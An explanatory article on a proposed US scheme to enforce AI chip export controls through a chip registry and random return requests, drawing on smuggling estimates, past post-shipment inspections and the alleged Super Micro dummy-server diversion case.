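# Random physical inspection of AI chips to detect smuggling and tampering

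## AI chip export controls and the proposal to recall chips at random

Random physical inspection is a proposed way to enforce United States export controls on AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. A US agency would keep a central registry of each exported chip's identifier, owner and declared location. About every two weeks, it would select some chips at random and order their owners to send them to an inspection office within a day or two. Inspectors would confirm that each chip is the one they asked for, look for signs that somebody has opened or altered it, and post it back. An owner who had already passed a selected chip on to a forbidden buyer would be unable to send it.

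### What the United States restricts, and why

Nvidia's H100 is the best-known AI chip; Google and AMD design others. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) distinguished AI chips from the graphics processors in gaming computers by how fast they exchange data with one another. This speed matters because developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The recall proposal depends on a single chip being small enough to send by parcel.

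The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for civilian goods with military uses. It decides which goods need a licence for which destinations and buyers, rules on licence applications, and sends officials abroad to check on exported goods. It can fine both American and foreign firms, while the Justice Department handles criminal cases. BIS placed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Its stated reason for the controls is military. BIS warns in the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, that adversaries could use large amounts of computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

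China is the main target of the export controls, though the ban is no longer total. Exporters may not sell it the most advanced American chips, but since January 2026 BIS has considered applications case by case for a somewhat older class, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Newsday reported that month that the conditions include a third-party review of the chips before export, a bar on military use, and a cap of half the number sold to US customers. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October but then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Some 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong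 in November because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The controls also reach well beyond China. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of chips being diverted to a place or user that the rules forbid. Exports to buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule restricts data centres anywhere from renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so a data centre can now break the rules without moving any chips, and a recall would not reveal the violation.

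Because there are so many licences and exemptions, an inspector cannot tell whether a chip was smuggled just by knowing which country it is in. An H200 in Shenzhen may be lawful or smuggled, depending on the licence for that shipment. Someone therefore has to know where each chip is supposed to be. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) starts from the problem that BIS had no reliable way of knowing this. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald wrote the working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

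### From designer to owner

The way chips reach their users makes the gap hard to close. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways they are then sold. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through distributors, which rarely deal with end customers and sell mostly to resellers. There are only a few big distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but the resellers are numerous, mostly small, and scattered across the world.

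After the first lawful sale in this chain, legal responsibility weakens and chips become harder to trace. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they know that the buyer intends to divert it, though BIS guidance requires them to ask questions when a deal shows warning signs. A foreign reseller is still bound by US export law, but BIS would need access to company records abroad to trace its sales. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without formal cooperation from the government concerned.

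A request to return a chip goes directly to its last recorded owner. The owner may not have the chip on hand, since many companies keep their hardware in someone else's data centre. The CNAS proposal makes the owner responsible for arranging the return with whoever holds the chip.

### How many chips have gone astray

In an October 2023 paper for CNAS, Fist and Grunewald's best guess was that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. Small entrepreneurs seemed to be doing most of the smuggling.

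Estimates are now far higher. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and about 3 per cent of the world's. A chip's capacity in H100-equivalents is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the same figure for the H100. On this scale, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as 126 H100-equivalents, while a batch of 50,000 chips, most of them the newer B200, counts as about 111,000.

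Because inspectors check individual chips, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more useful here than its estimate of computing capacity. It puts the total at about 466,000, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. These figures are far higher than the old guess of hundreds, but that guess covered a year in which the tighter rules of October 2023 had barely begun to push buyers towards smugglers. Fist and Grunewald expected growth and thought that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. The top of their simulated range was in the hundreds of thousands. Smuggling seems to have exceeded their central forecast and reached that upper range.

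Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. Its researchers first collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from the 2026 indictment of people connected with Super Micro and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Many of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. After adjusting for false reports and undiscovered smuggling, the researchers reached a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000.

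The agreement between the two estimates gives them some support, but both ranges are wide, and the second calculation relies heavily on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist. Other evidence points the same way. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although the data were patchy. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

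The weakest estimate in the calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had no direct measurement for chips. Random inspection could supply part of that measurement. Indictments and news stories begin with a suspicion or a leak, whereas a random draw can select a diverted chip whose owner nobody suspects, if the chip is in the registry.

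### One request, from draw to return

Suppose a company in Malaysia owns an H100 whose serial number is drawn at random. BIS notifies the company. A technician takes the chip out of its server, as technicians already do when a chip fails, and perhaps fits a spare lent by BIS. Within 24 to 48 hours, the deadline Avellar and Grunewald suggest, the company gives the chip to an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, addressed to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline is meant to be too short for anyone to retrieve the chip from China first. Staff at the office check the carrier's receipt to see where the parcel was sent from, compare the chip's identifiers with the registry and examine it for tampering. In the CNAS version, they send it back within a day or two. If the chip arrives late or altered, or never arrives, BIS can investigate its current and previous owners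 or send officials to the site.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of work on arms control. In March 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard, asked how one government could verify that another was keeping to agreed limits on training large AI models. In Shavit's design, each chip would record, at random moments, a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. A state that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have used so many chips that the sample would very probably include at least one holding the evidence. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the chosen chips to a neutral site, which might suit owners who did not want foreign inspectors on site.

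The inspection would begin with the serial number. If it matched, inspectors would know that they had the right chip and that the owner had not secretly resold it. For Shavit, this check was a preliminary to reading the records, but it became the main purpose of inspection in later proposals for export enforcement.

A month later, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined how well such checking had worked for nuclear material. States that have signed nonproliferation treaties declare what they hold, and international inspectors verify the declarations. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty through its chips would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had managed, and an appendix sketched how inspectors might check accounts of AI chips. However, an earlier system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared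 sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A chip registry would have a similar gap, because a random draw from it can't select unregistered chips.

In an October 2023 report for CNAS, Fist and Grunewald adapted the idea from treaty verification to export controls. Their version requires no agreement between rival states. Inspectors would check a chip's identity, origin and condition, and would not need a record of what it had computed. They recommended that BIS pilot a registry and an inspection programme, with the modest goal of detecting smuggling on the scale of 10,000 chips or more within six months. By their sampling formula, this would have required about 500 inspections a year for the roughly one million controlled chips then abroad. If Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is roughly right, smugglers have since been moving about fourteen times the 10,000-chip threshold every six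 months.

The name "random return requests" comes from Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper first appeared in August 2026 as a report of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They compare ten ways of checking on exported chips and rate this one highly effective, though "relatively invasive" for the owner. They base the rating on their own judgement, not on a trial. To limit the cost, they suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, which all came under the new licence requirement three months later.

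The pilot that Fist and Grunewald asked for does not appear to have begun. Avellar and Grunewald classify the method as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls, and they describe the registry as something BIS could create. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions neither a registry nor a return programme. One bill before the Senate would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

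### Missing chips and altered chips

Inspectors would look for chips that are not where they should be and chips that somebody has altered. Missing chips matter because of where they may have gone, but mainly in large numbers. In 2023, CNAS estimated that an AI lab needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier model, so a few missing chips would make little difference. An inspection programme can therefore be effective without finding every diverted chip. Inspectors also don't need laboratory tests to detect a missing chip, because it fails to turn up for inspection.

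When an altered chip is sent in for inspection, the staff have to recognise the alteration. Often its purpose would be to hide that another chip is missing. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could move the serial number from one chip to another, or send in a replica with the right markings. An inspector who only read the label would record the smuggled chip as present.

A genuine chip in its proper place may still have had its security functions tampered with. Many AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key stored inside them, a process called attestation. Location verification builds on attestation. Trusted servers at known places send the chip a signal and estimate its distance from how quickly it responds. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat such protections, but also that most of these attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard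 to hide from someone examining it. For now, disguise is the more pressing concern for export enforcement, since BIS does not yet rely on chips to report their own location. Nvidia is developing location verification for its Blackwell chips, and if BIS comes to depend on those location reports, it will need some assurance that owners have not tampered with the hardware that produces them.

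## The record of on-site inspections

The US government already sends officials abroad to inspect some exports after delivery, a check called a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department was using these checks on powerful computers in the late 1990s, when Congress ordered it to inspect every one sent to certain countries. A recall programme would avoid some but not all of the difficulties that followed.

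### How a check runs

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes how the Commerce Department carried out on-site checks at the time. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits government departments for Congress. Commerce usually sent two agents on a two- to three-week trip to one or more countries. On the same trip, the agents vetted companies that wanted to buy controlled goods and explained the US rules to local businesses. Commerce could also ask commercial officers at a US embassy or consulate to do a check.

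At the site, the officials noted the computer's serial number and, if they could tell, whether anyone had upgraded it. If the owner had sold it or passed it on, they recorded the new address and a contact's name. They asked what the computer was for and who could use it remotely. They also looked for signs of military ownership or weapons work, and considered whether the room's security seemed too strict for a commercial business.

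A result was favourable if somebody had seen the computer and nothing contradicted the licence or exemption for its export from the United States. If the actual use differed from the declared use, the result was unfavourable and Commerce's enforcement office could investigate.

An on-site visit is much better at showing where a computer is than how it is used. *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the audit office, cited Energy Department officials who thought a computer's use was easy to conceal. Specialists could determine the use by examining the computer's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive. The difficulty of verifying use matters less for chip smuggling, where the main question is whether the chips are still there.

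For a modern data centre, Avellar and Grunewald recommend doing much of the work before inspectors travel. The company would send its export licence, a list of its chips by serial number, a map of its racks, and logs showing when the chips arrived. On site, inspectors would count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample, and take photographs stamped with the time and place.

Inspectors need a reliable list of the chips a company should have, to compare with what they find, and BIS often lacks one. Its licence applications and export filings show what exporters have shipped to a company over the years, which may differ from what the company should hold now. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one pre-approved category, but its general record-keeping rules don't require either. Without a list, an inspector can still notice that a building is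 far too small for the chips supposedly inside it. To catch anything subtler, inspectors would need something like the registry that the recall proposal also depends on.

### A law requiring a check on every computer

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers, leaving exporters to find out whether a customer had military connections. The following year, several of these computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997.

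Exporters now had to notify Commerce before selling a high-performance computer to any of 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns. Commerce also had to carry out a post-shipment verification on every computer sent to these countries that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, even if the sale needed no licence. The law set no deadline for these checks.

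In the law's first year, exporters shipped 390 computers that it covered. Commerce had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 per cent, by the time it reported to Congress.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
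| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Commerce judged all 104 checks favourable, but that count leaves out the one check known to have found serious trouble, which was still unfinished. It involved a distributor that had received two computers and apparently sold them to a military user in violation of the export rules. Because Commerce opened an investigation, the two computers are counted among the 286 not yet verified.

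China accounts for most of the gap. Exporters shipped 105 of the computers there before June 1998, while the Chinese government still did not allow the checks because it considered them an infringement of sovereignty. It then agreed to an arrangement with Commerce, but another 82 computers arrived without the end-user certificate the arrangement called for. A Chinese ministry issues the certificate, and Commerce did not require US exporters to obtain one until early 1999. Commerce told the auditors that trying to visit any of these 187 computers would be futile and a poor use of its limited resources.

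The arrangement gave American officials little power even when the paperwork was in order. Johnson told the Senate that China treated each request for a check as non-binding and decided whether and when to allow it. A Chinese ministry would carry out the inspection, and US embassy staff could attend only if invited. China would also permit no check on a computer that had been in the country for more than six months, so a buyer could wait that long and then pass a computer to the military without risking an inspection.

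Outside China, Commerce had checked 103 of 199 computers, or just over half. Most of the other 96 were unchecked for practical reasons: 32 were waiting for an embassy or consulate to act on a request, and 55 were scheduled for the following year. The remaining nine included cancelled exports, computers that had ended up outside the law's scope, and the two under investigation.

Commerce complained that the mandate forced it to pull enforcement staff from investigations and other preventive work. It also predicted that it would soon be unable to do all the checks, since computers were becoming more powerful and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not identify any other check it had missed for lack of staff and had no analysis showing when the task would become impossible.

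The reply showed that Commerce had little evidence for its complaint, but the prediction was reasonable. A fixed threshold covers more computers every year as ordinary machines improve. The government raised its licensing thresholds in 1999 for this reason, yet the duty to inspect still began at 2,000 million operations per second. AI chips present the same problem on a much larger scale. The 1998 law covered 390 computers in its first year, while CNAS put the number of controlled AI chips abroad in 2023 at about a million. Inspectors can check many chips in one visit, but they would still have to visit every site. Checking a random sample would avoid this, whether inspectors travel to the chips or owners send the chips to them.

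### Checks on 6 per cent of licences

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), Commerce approved 7,680 licences to export "dual-use" goods to countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, and completed 428 post-shipment verifications on those licences, or about 6 per cent. These figures cover all goods with both civilian and military uses, from computers to thermal cameras and chemicals.

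Commerce officials chose the checks by looking at the destination, the item, its intended use and the companies involved. Nearly three-quarters of the checks included what they called choke-point technologies, which would greatly help a country to develop advanced weapons. This was a sensible way to use a small staff. Officials rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, but because they had chosen the checks this way, one can't infer how many of the other licensed exports were where they should be. A random sample would allow such an estimate, provided that inspectors could recognise a bad case.

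In 62 of the 428 checks, agents gave a favourable rating to goods that no agent had seen. These made up more than a sixth of all the favourable ratings. Sometimes the goods were portable and away from the site, and sometimes the owner had built them into another product or used them up. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere in the country. The agents talked to company officials and rated the check favourable.

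Agents carried out 104 of the checks at the importer's office, although another firm was using the goods, and rated 57 of these checks favourable. An importer's sales records can't prove that its customer still has the item. AI chips also often pass through distributors and resellers, so a check at the first buyer's office would have the same weakness.

The agents also lacked technical training. GAO surveyed all 35 who had taken part in the checks, and 26 replied. More than three-quarters of the respondents had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields that together accounted for 89 per cent of the checks. Computers were among the easier items to assess, and about two-thirds of the agents found it easy to judge whether a digital computer met its licence conditions. Even so, 22 of the 26 said more training in key technologies would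 help. Commerce planned to begin one-day courses before inspection trips in November 2003.

Many owners did not know exactly which licence conditions they had to meet. Of 25 companies the auditors visited or interviewed in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, only five had a copy of the conditions. Nine reported that US officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Commerce required exporters to pass the conditions on to their customers, but did not require them to do so in writing.

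Access had improved in some places. Hong Kong let US officials check whatever they wished, and Russia always admitted them, though its government bodies sometimes wanted notice. India had refused access to some facilities but in May 2003 opened all the facilities the agents asked to see. China still limited the number of checks each year. Commerce's agents have no authority to conduct investigations during these visits abroad, so the department could do little without the host government's cooperation.

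An unfavourable result had modest consequences. After 81 unfavourable checks worldwide over the three years, Commerce placed 53 companies on an internal watch list. Listing meant closer scrutiny of a company's future licence applications, but not automatic refusal. One senior official described an unfavourable check as the opinion of two individuals. Commerce officials said that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment verification, though their database did not record what had prompted each case.

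Commerce objected that the auditors expected too much of the checks, which were only one of many sources of information. GAO pointed out that Commerce itself, in its June 2000 guidance, had called them the first line of defence once goods were abroad. GAO acknowledged that the checks might deter some misuse, which a count of unfavourable results cannot measure. Still, three years of visits had produced little that Commerce could use in court. A recall programme would have a similar problem if BIS failed to follow up on missing chips.

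### Staff and money

Each on-site check takes a lot of staff time. The 428 checks, spread over eight countries, averaged about 143 a year. At the time, Commerce had enforcement officers stationed at its embassies in China and the United Arab Emirates and planned to add more in Hong Kong, India and Russia, but US-based agents still made most of the checks. The CNAS proposal calls for 500 or so chip inspections a year, more than three times as many, and the inspectors would not have to travel. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a visit can cover a whole shipment, while a parcel contains a single chip.

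BIS now has more controls to enforce and still struggles to keep up. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full amount would close the gap between its resources and its duties, and they blame outdated technology as well as the budget. They rate both on-site checks and return requests highly effective, but they consider on-site checks too expensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

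Another proposal is for private auditors accredited by BIS to carry out some of the inspections. No such accreditation system exists yet. Any such system would have to guard against auditors who are too close to the companies they inspect, a problem that prosecutors have alleged in the Super Micro case.

### The dummy servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men associated with Super Micro of conspiring to send servers containing controlled Nvidia chips to China without a licence (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The men were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as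 a broker and "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the account below consists of the prosecutors' allegations.

The servers officially went to a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls "Company-1" and Asia Times places in Thailand. At the defendants' direction, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Many were assembled in the United States, sent to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth took this route between late April and mid-May 2025.

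As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases. The leases were meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

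The defendants also staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real product, for auditors to see at the sites where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some of these dummies were in a rented warehouse when the manufacturer conducted an audit in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification, and the conspirators reused some of the dummy servers. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker unboxed the dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their packaging, then put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them doing this.

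Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, report that during the visit one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer about the servers, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed it.

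Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the charges were announced. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it is cooperating with the authorities.

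If the allegations are true, the smugglers had learned what inspectors ordinarily check. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would have found matching stickers on boxes of the right kind. The equipment was in storage, so nobody could expect the servers to be running. The smugglers also knew about the visit early enough to prepare for it.

Avellar and Grunewald propose several remedies. Companies should submit the names and credentials of their representatives in advance, so that inspectors can verify who is showing them round. Inspectors should test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. Some visits could be unannounced. To be more certain of a chip's identity, inspectors could switch the chip on and verify its identity through attestation, although this would take more time and money than reading a serial number.

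After the arrests, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to suspend Nvidia's export licences for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia until officials had verified the end users in person, Asia Times reported. Traditional visits would not be enough, because the dummy servers were built to fool inspectors on such visits.

Under a return request, Company-1 could not have chosen which equipment to present or kept the inspector in a warehouse that its associates had prepared. Instead of many empty shells, it would have needed a copy of one particular chip that was convincing enough to pass individual examination at a US office. But the request would still have had to reach the right company, and BIS would have needed a record showing that Company-1 owned that chip.

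## The registry and the duty to answer a request

BIS can request a chip only if it has that chip on record and knows who should have it. Gaps in the registry also make a clean round of inspections weaker evidence that chips are not being smuggled. CNAS calculated that if smugglers had taken 10,000 of a million controlled chips, 229 random requests would have a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one smuggled chip. That assumes every smuggled chip is in the registry. If half of them were not, the chance would fall to about 68 per cent. If none of them were, it would be zero no matter how many chips BIS requested.

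### What the registry would record

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) set out the registry's basic contents shortly before the CNAS paper appeared. Anyone who exported an AI chip, re-exported it to another country or transferred it to a new user within a foreign country would report the transaction to BIS. The report would give the chip's serial number or a more secure identifier, its model, the end user and the facility that should house it. CNAS added a duty to report when a chip is resold, lost or destroyed.

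The registry has to list individual chips, not just totals, because a smuggler can run a real data centre as cover. Grunewald and Aird imagined a cloud company that buys about 8,000 chips a year, sends 80 per cent of them to China and rents out the rest to genuine customers. A visiting inspector would find a working business with the right sort of equipment. But if BIS had all 8,000 serial numbers and picked one at random, there would be a four in five chance of picking a chip that was in China.

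"End user" is too loose a term for the registry, because one company may use chips that another owns or operates. Grunewald and Aird give the example of OpenAI, which had exclusive use of thousands of Nvidia chips that Microsoft housed, managed and probably owned. The registry therefore needs separate entries for the owner, who receives the request, and the operator, whose technicians can remove the chip. It also needs the facility's address, so that BIS can choose an inspection office and check that the parcel came from the right place.

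Reports of loss and scrapping protect honest owners from having to produce a chip that no longer exists, but a company could also sell chips to a smuggler and report them as scrapped, which would remove them from the draw. BIS would therefore need some proof, such as the dead chip itself or the manufacturer's record of replacing it. A person involved in one large order told Grunewald and Aird that the only contact with Nvidia afterwards was to get broken chips replaced, so Nvidia probably has such records for many chips.

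### Where the data would come from

Exporters already have reason to collect much of this information. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises them to ask whether a customer will use, stock or resell the chips, who the next buyer is, and where the chips will be installed. The guidance treats an unknown installation address as a warning sign. But it is voluntary and does not cover serial numbers, and the answers stay in the exporter's files.

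CNAS would make reporting compulsory by having BIS require a licence for each sale. BIS would normally grant the licence (a "presumption of approval"), on condition that the exporter reported the chips. An obvious place for this condition would be the licences that exporters have needed since November 2026 for Singapore and four other high-risk countries. BIS could also ask for serial numbers in the reports that exporters file on exempt sales to US companies in those countries.

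BIS could require reports even where no licence is necessary. It already requires exporters to report certain shipments of more than 100 thermal imaging cameras to allied countries, even though those shipments do not need an individual licence.

The closest precedent is the reporting rule for high-performance computers, 15 CFR 743.2, which dates from the export controls of the 1990s. Under the rule's text in the government's online code (eCFR, *High performance computers*), exporters must report each shipment by the end of the following month. They give the end user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number, and the model and serial numbers, and certify that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. They send the report by courier to the Commerce Department. Grunewald and Aird described the rule in 2023 as old and no longer in use, but it was still in the code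 in July 2026.

BIS could copy most of that list for AI chips, but the computer rule records only who received the goods at the time of export. It does not require updates after a resale, or a separate entry for the company that houses the machine. Because of the reporting deadline, a chip could also be abroad for almost two months before entering the registry.

The twice-yearly reports from approved data centres are closer to an up-to-date record. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created this category of data centre. A data centre that passes one thorough review can then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that each report must list the current inventory, with the date each item arrived and who received it. Companies that re-export chips to these data centres must also report twice a year and name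 any intermediaries.

These inventories show what a company has now, which shipping records cannot. But they cover the companies that BIS has examined most closely, where smuggling is presumably least likely. They also go out of date, and with a draw every two weeks, BIS would make about 13 draws before the next inventory arrived.

### Chips that are missing or wrongly listed

A registry of exports would not include chips sold inside the United States and then smuggled out. A smuggler could set up an American front company, buy chips as a domestic customer and ship them abroad under a false description. In 2023 Chinese vendors told Reuters that one of their two main sources of chips was surplus from Nvidia's large shipments to big US companies.

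Grunewald and Aird still considered this route less promising for large-scale smuggling. US customs officers are more likely than those elsewhere to notice an illegal shipment, and both chipmakers and BIS can more easily check an American buyer. A duty to report domestic sales would close the gap, but Grunewald and Aird were unsure whether BIS has the authority to impose one. Without that duty, inspections that found no problems would provide no evidence about chips smuggled directly from the United States, and smugglers would have a new reason to prefer that route.

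If owners and exporters had to report only new transactions, a chip exported before the registry began would not enter it until its next lawful sale, and a smuggled chip might never enter it. At first, a clean inspection result would therefore cover only a small part of the chips abroad.

BIS could fill this gap by asking exporters for records of their past sales. The records would often be out of date, but they would at least name the first buyers. They could also help expose old smuggling, because many of the chips already smuggled into China were probably first sold lawfully by an exporter that recorded the sale. BIS could start tracing those chips by sending a request to the first buyer.

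Foreign resellers are harder to cover. Avellar and Grunewald would like the registry to include re-exports, but they doubt that resellers and governments everywhere would cooperate. If a Malaysian company sells a chip to an Indonesian one and neither reports it, BIS will send its request to Malaysia and get nothing back. The chip could be in Shenzhen or in a lawful data centre in Jakarta. Such gaps make a missing chip weaker evidence of smuggling, though they do not produce falsely clean results.

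Even a small share of outdated records could cause a lot of work. Suppose smugglers have taken 1 per cent of the registered chips, and another 2 per cent have moved lawfully without anyone updating the registry. Out of 500 requests a year, about five would name smuggled chips and ten would name chips with outdated records. BIS would have to investigate all fifteen. If it routinely excused missing chips as paperwork errors, smugglers could use the same excuse.

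A smuggler could also deliberately make a record misleading by reporting a sale to a shell company. Burga estimates in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that smugglers can set one up online within hours or days, for as little as a few thousand dollars. BIS could hold the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer confirmed the purchase. But a shell company could also confirm it, so somebody would have to check that the buyer was a real business with somewhere to put the chips.

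When one company owns a chip and another houses it, the main risk is delay, because an owner who rents space in a distant data centre may struggle to get a technician to the machine in time. If the registry also names the data centre's operator, BIS can contact both companies and compare their answers. For example, the operator could tell BIS that it never received the servers.

### Objections to a central record

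Grunewald and Aird expected cloud companies to complain of excessive monitoring. They answered this objection by noting that almost all controlled chips belong to large companies, not individuals, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already tracks some devices containing radioactive material through annual reports. The comparison is limited because that commission oversees American licence holders, whereas the US government would use a chip registry to learn how much computing power foreign companies own and where they keep it. Grunewald and Aird count this as a benefit, since it would help the US government assess other countries' AI capabilities. Some foreign governments would object for the same reason.

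Exporters would also have to spend time on reports. Major vendors already track each product in their sales software, and Grunewald and Aird estimated that extracting and sending the data would take about one full-time employee per exporting company. For the old computer rule, an official notice reproduced by vLex estimated 15 minutes of work per report. Both estimates are more realistic for a company like Dell than for a small reseller, which may have no such software. But chips become hard to trace at the reseller stage, so BIS could not simply exempt resellers.

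The registry would also need money that BIS did not have. Grunewald and Aird estimated that the registry and an inspection programme would together cost $10 million to $12 million a year to run, mostly for staff, and asked Congress to raise the agency's budget.

Bad data is a more fundamental problem. Exporters and resellers might fail to report their sales or report them falsely, and without inspections they would have little reason to report accurately beyond a wish to obey the law. Grunewald and Aird argue that random inspections would give them another reason. A company that sells a chip without reporting it remains the registered owner, and may later receive a request it cannot meet. A company that names a false buyer risks BIS asking that buyer for the chip.

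This argument works only for chips already in the registry. BIS would have to find unregistered chips by other means, such as comparing the registry with manufacturers' lists of the chips they have made, or looking up the serial numbers that inspectors see during on-site checks. Avellar and Grunewald also expect a central registry to help BIS spot contradictions between companies' reports.

Grunewald and Aird suggested that BIS could begin with the registry alone and add inspections if it came to suspect smuggling on a moderate or large scale. This fits poorly with their own answer about bad data, since nothing would keep the records accurate until inspections began. Smuggling has since grown well beyond that level, if Epoch AI's estimates are even roughly right.

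### What BIS can require, and from whom

BIS's legal authority is strongest over US exporters. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Act lets the agency regulate exports, re-exports and "in-country" transfers, and take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the Act. "In-country" here means within a foreign country, so sales between two companies inside the United States are not on the list, which helps explain the doubt about domestic reporting.

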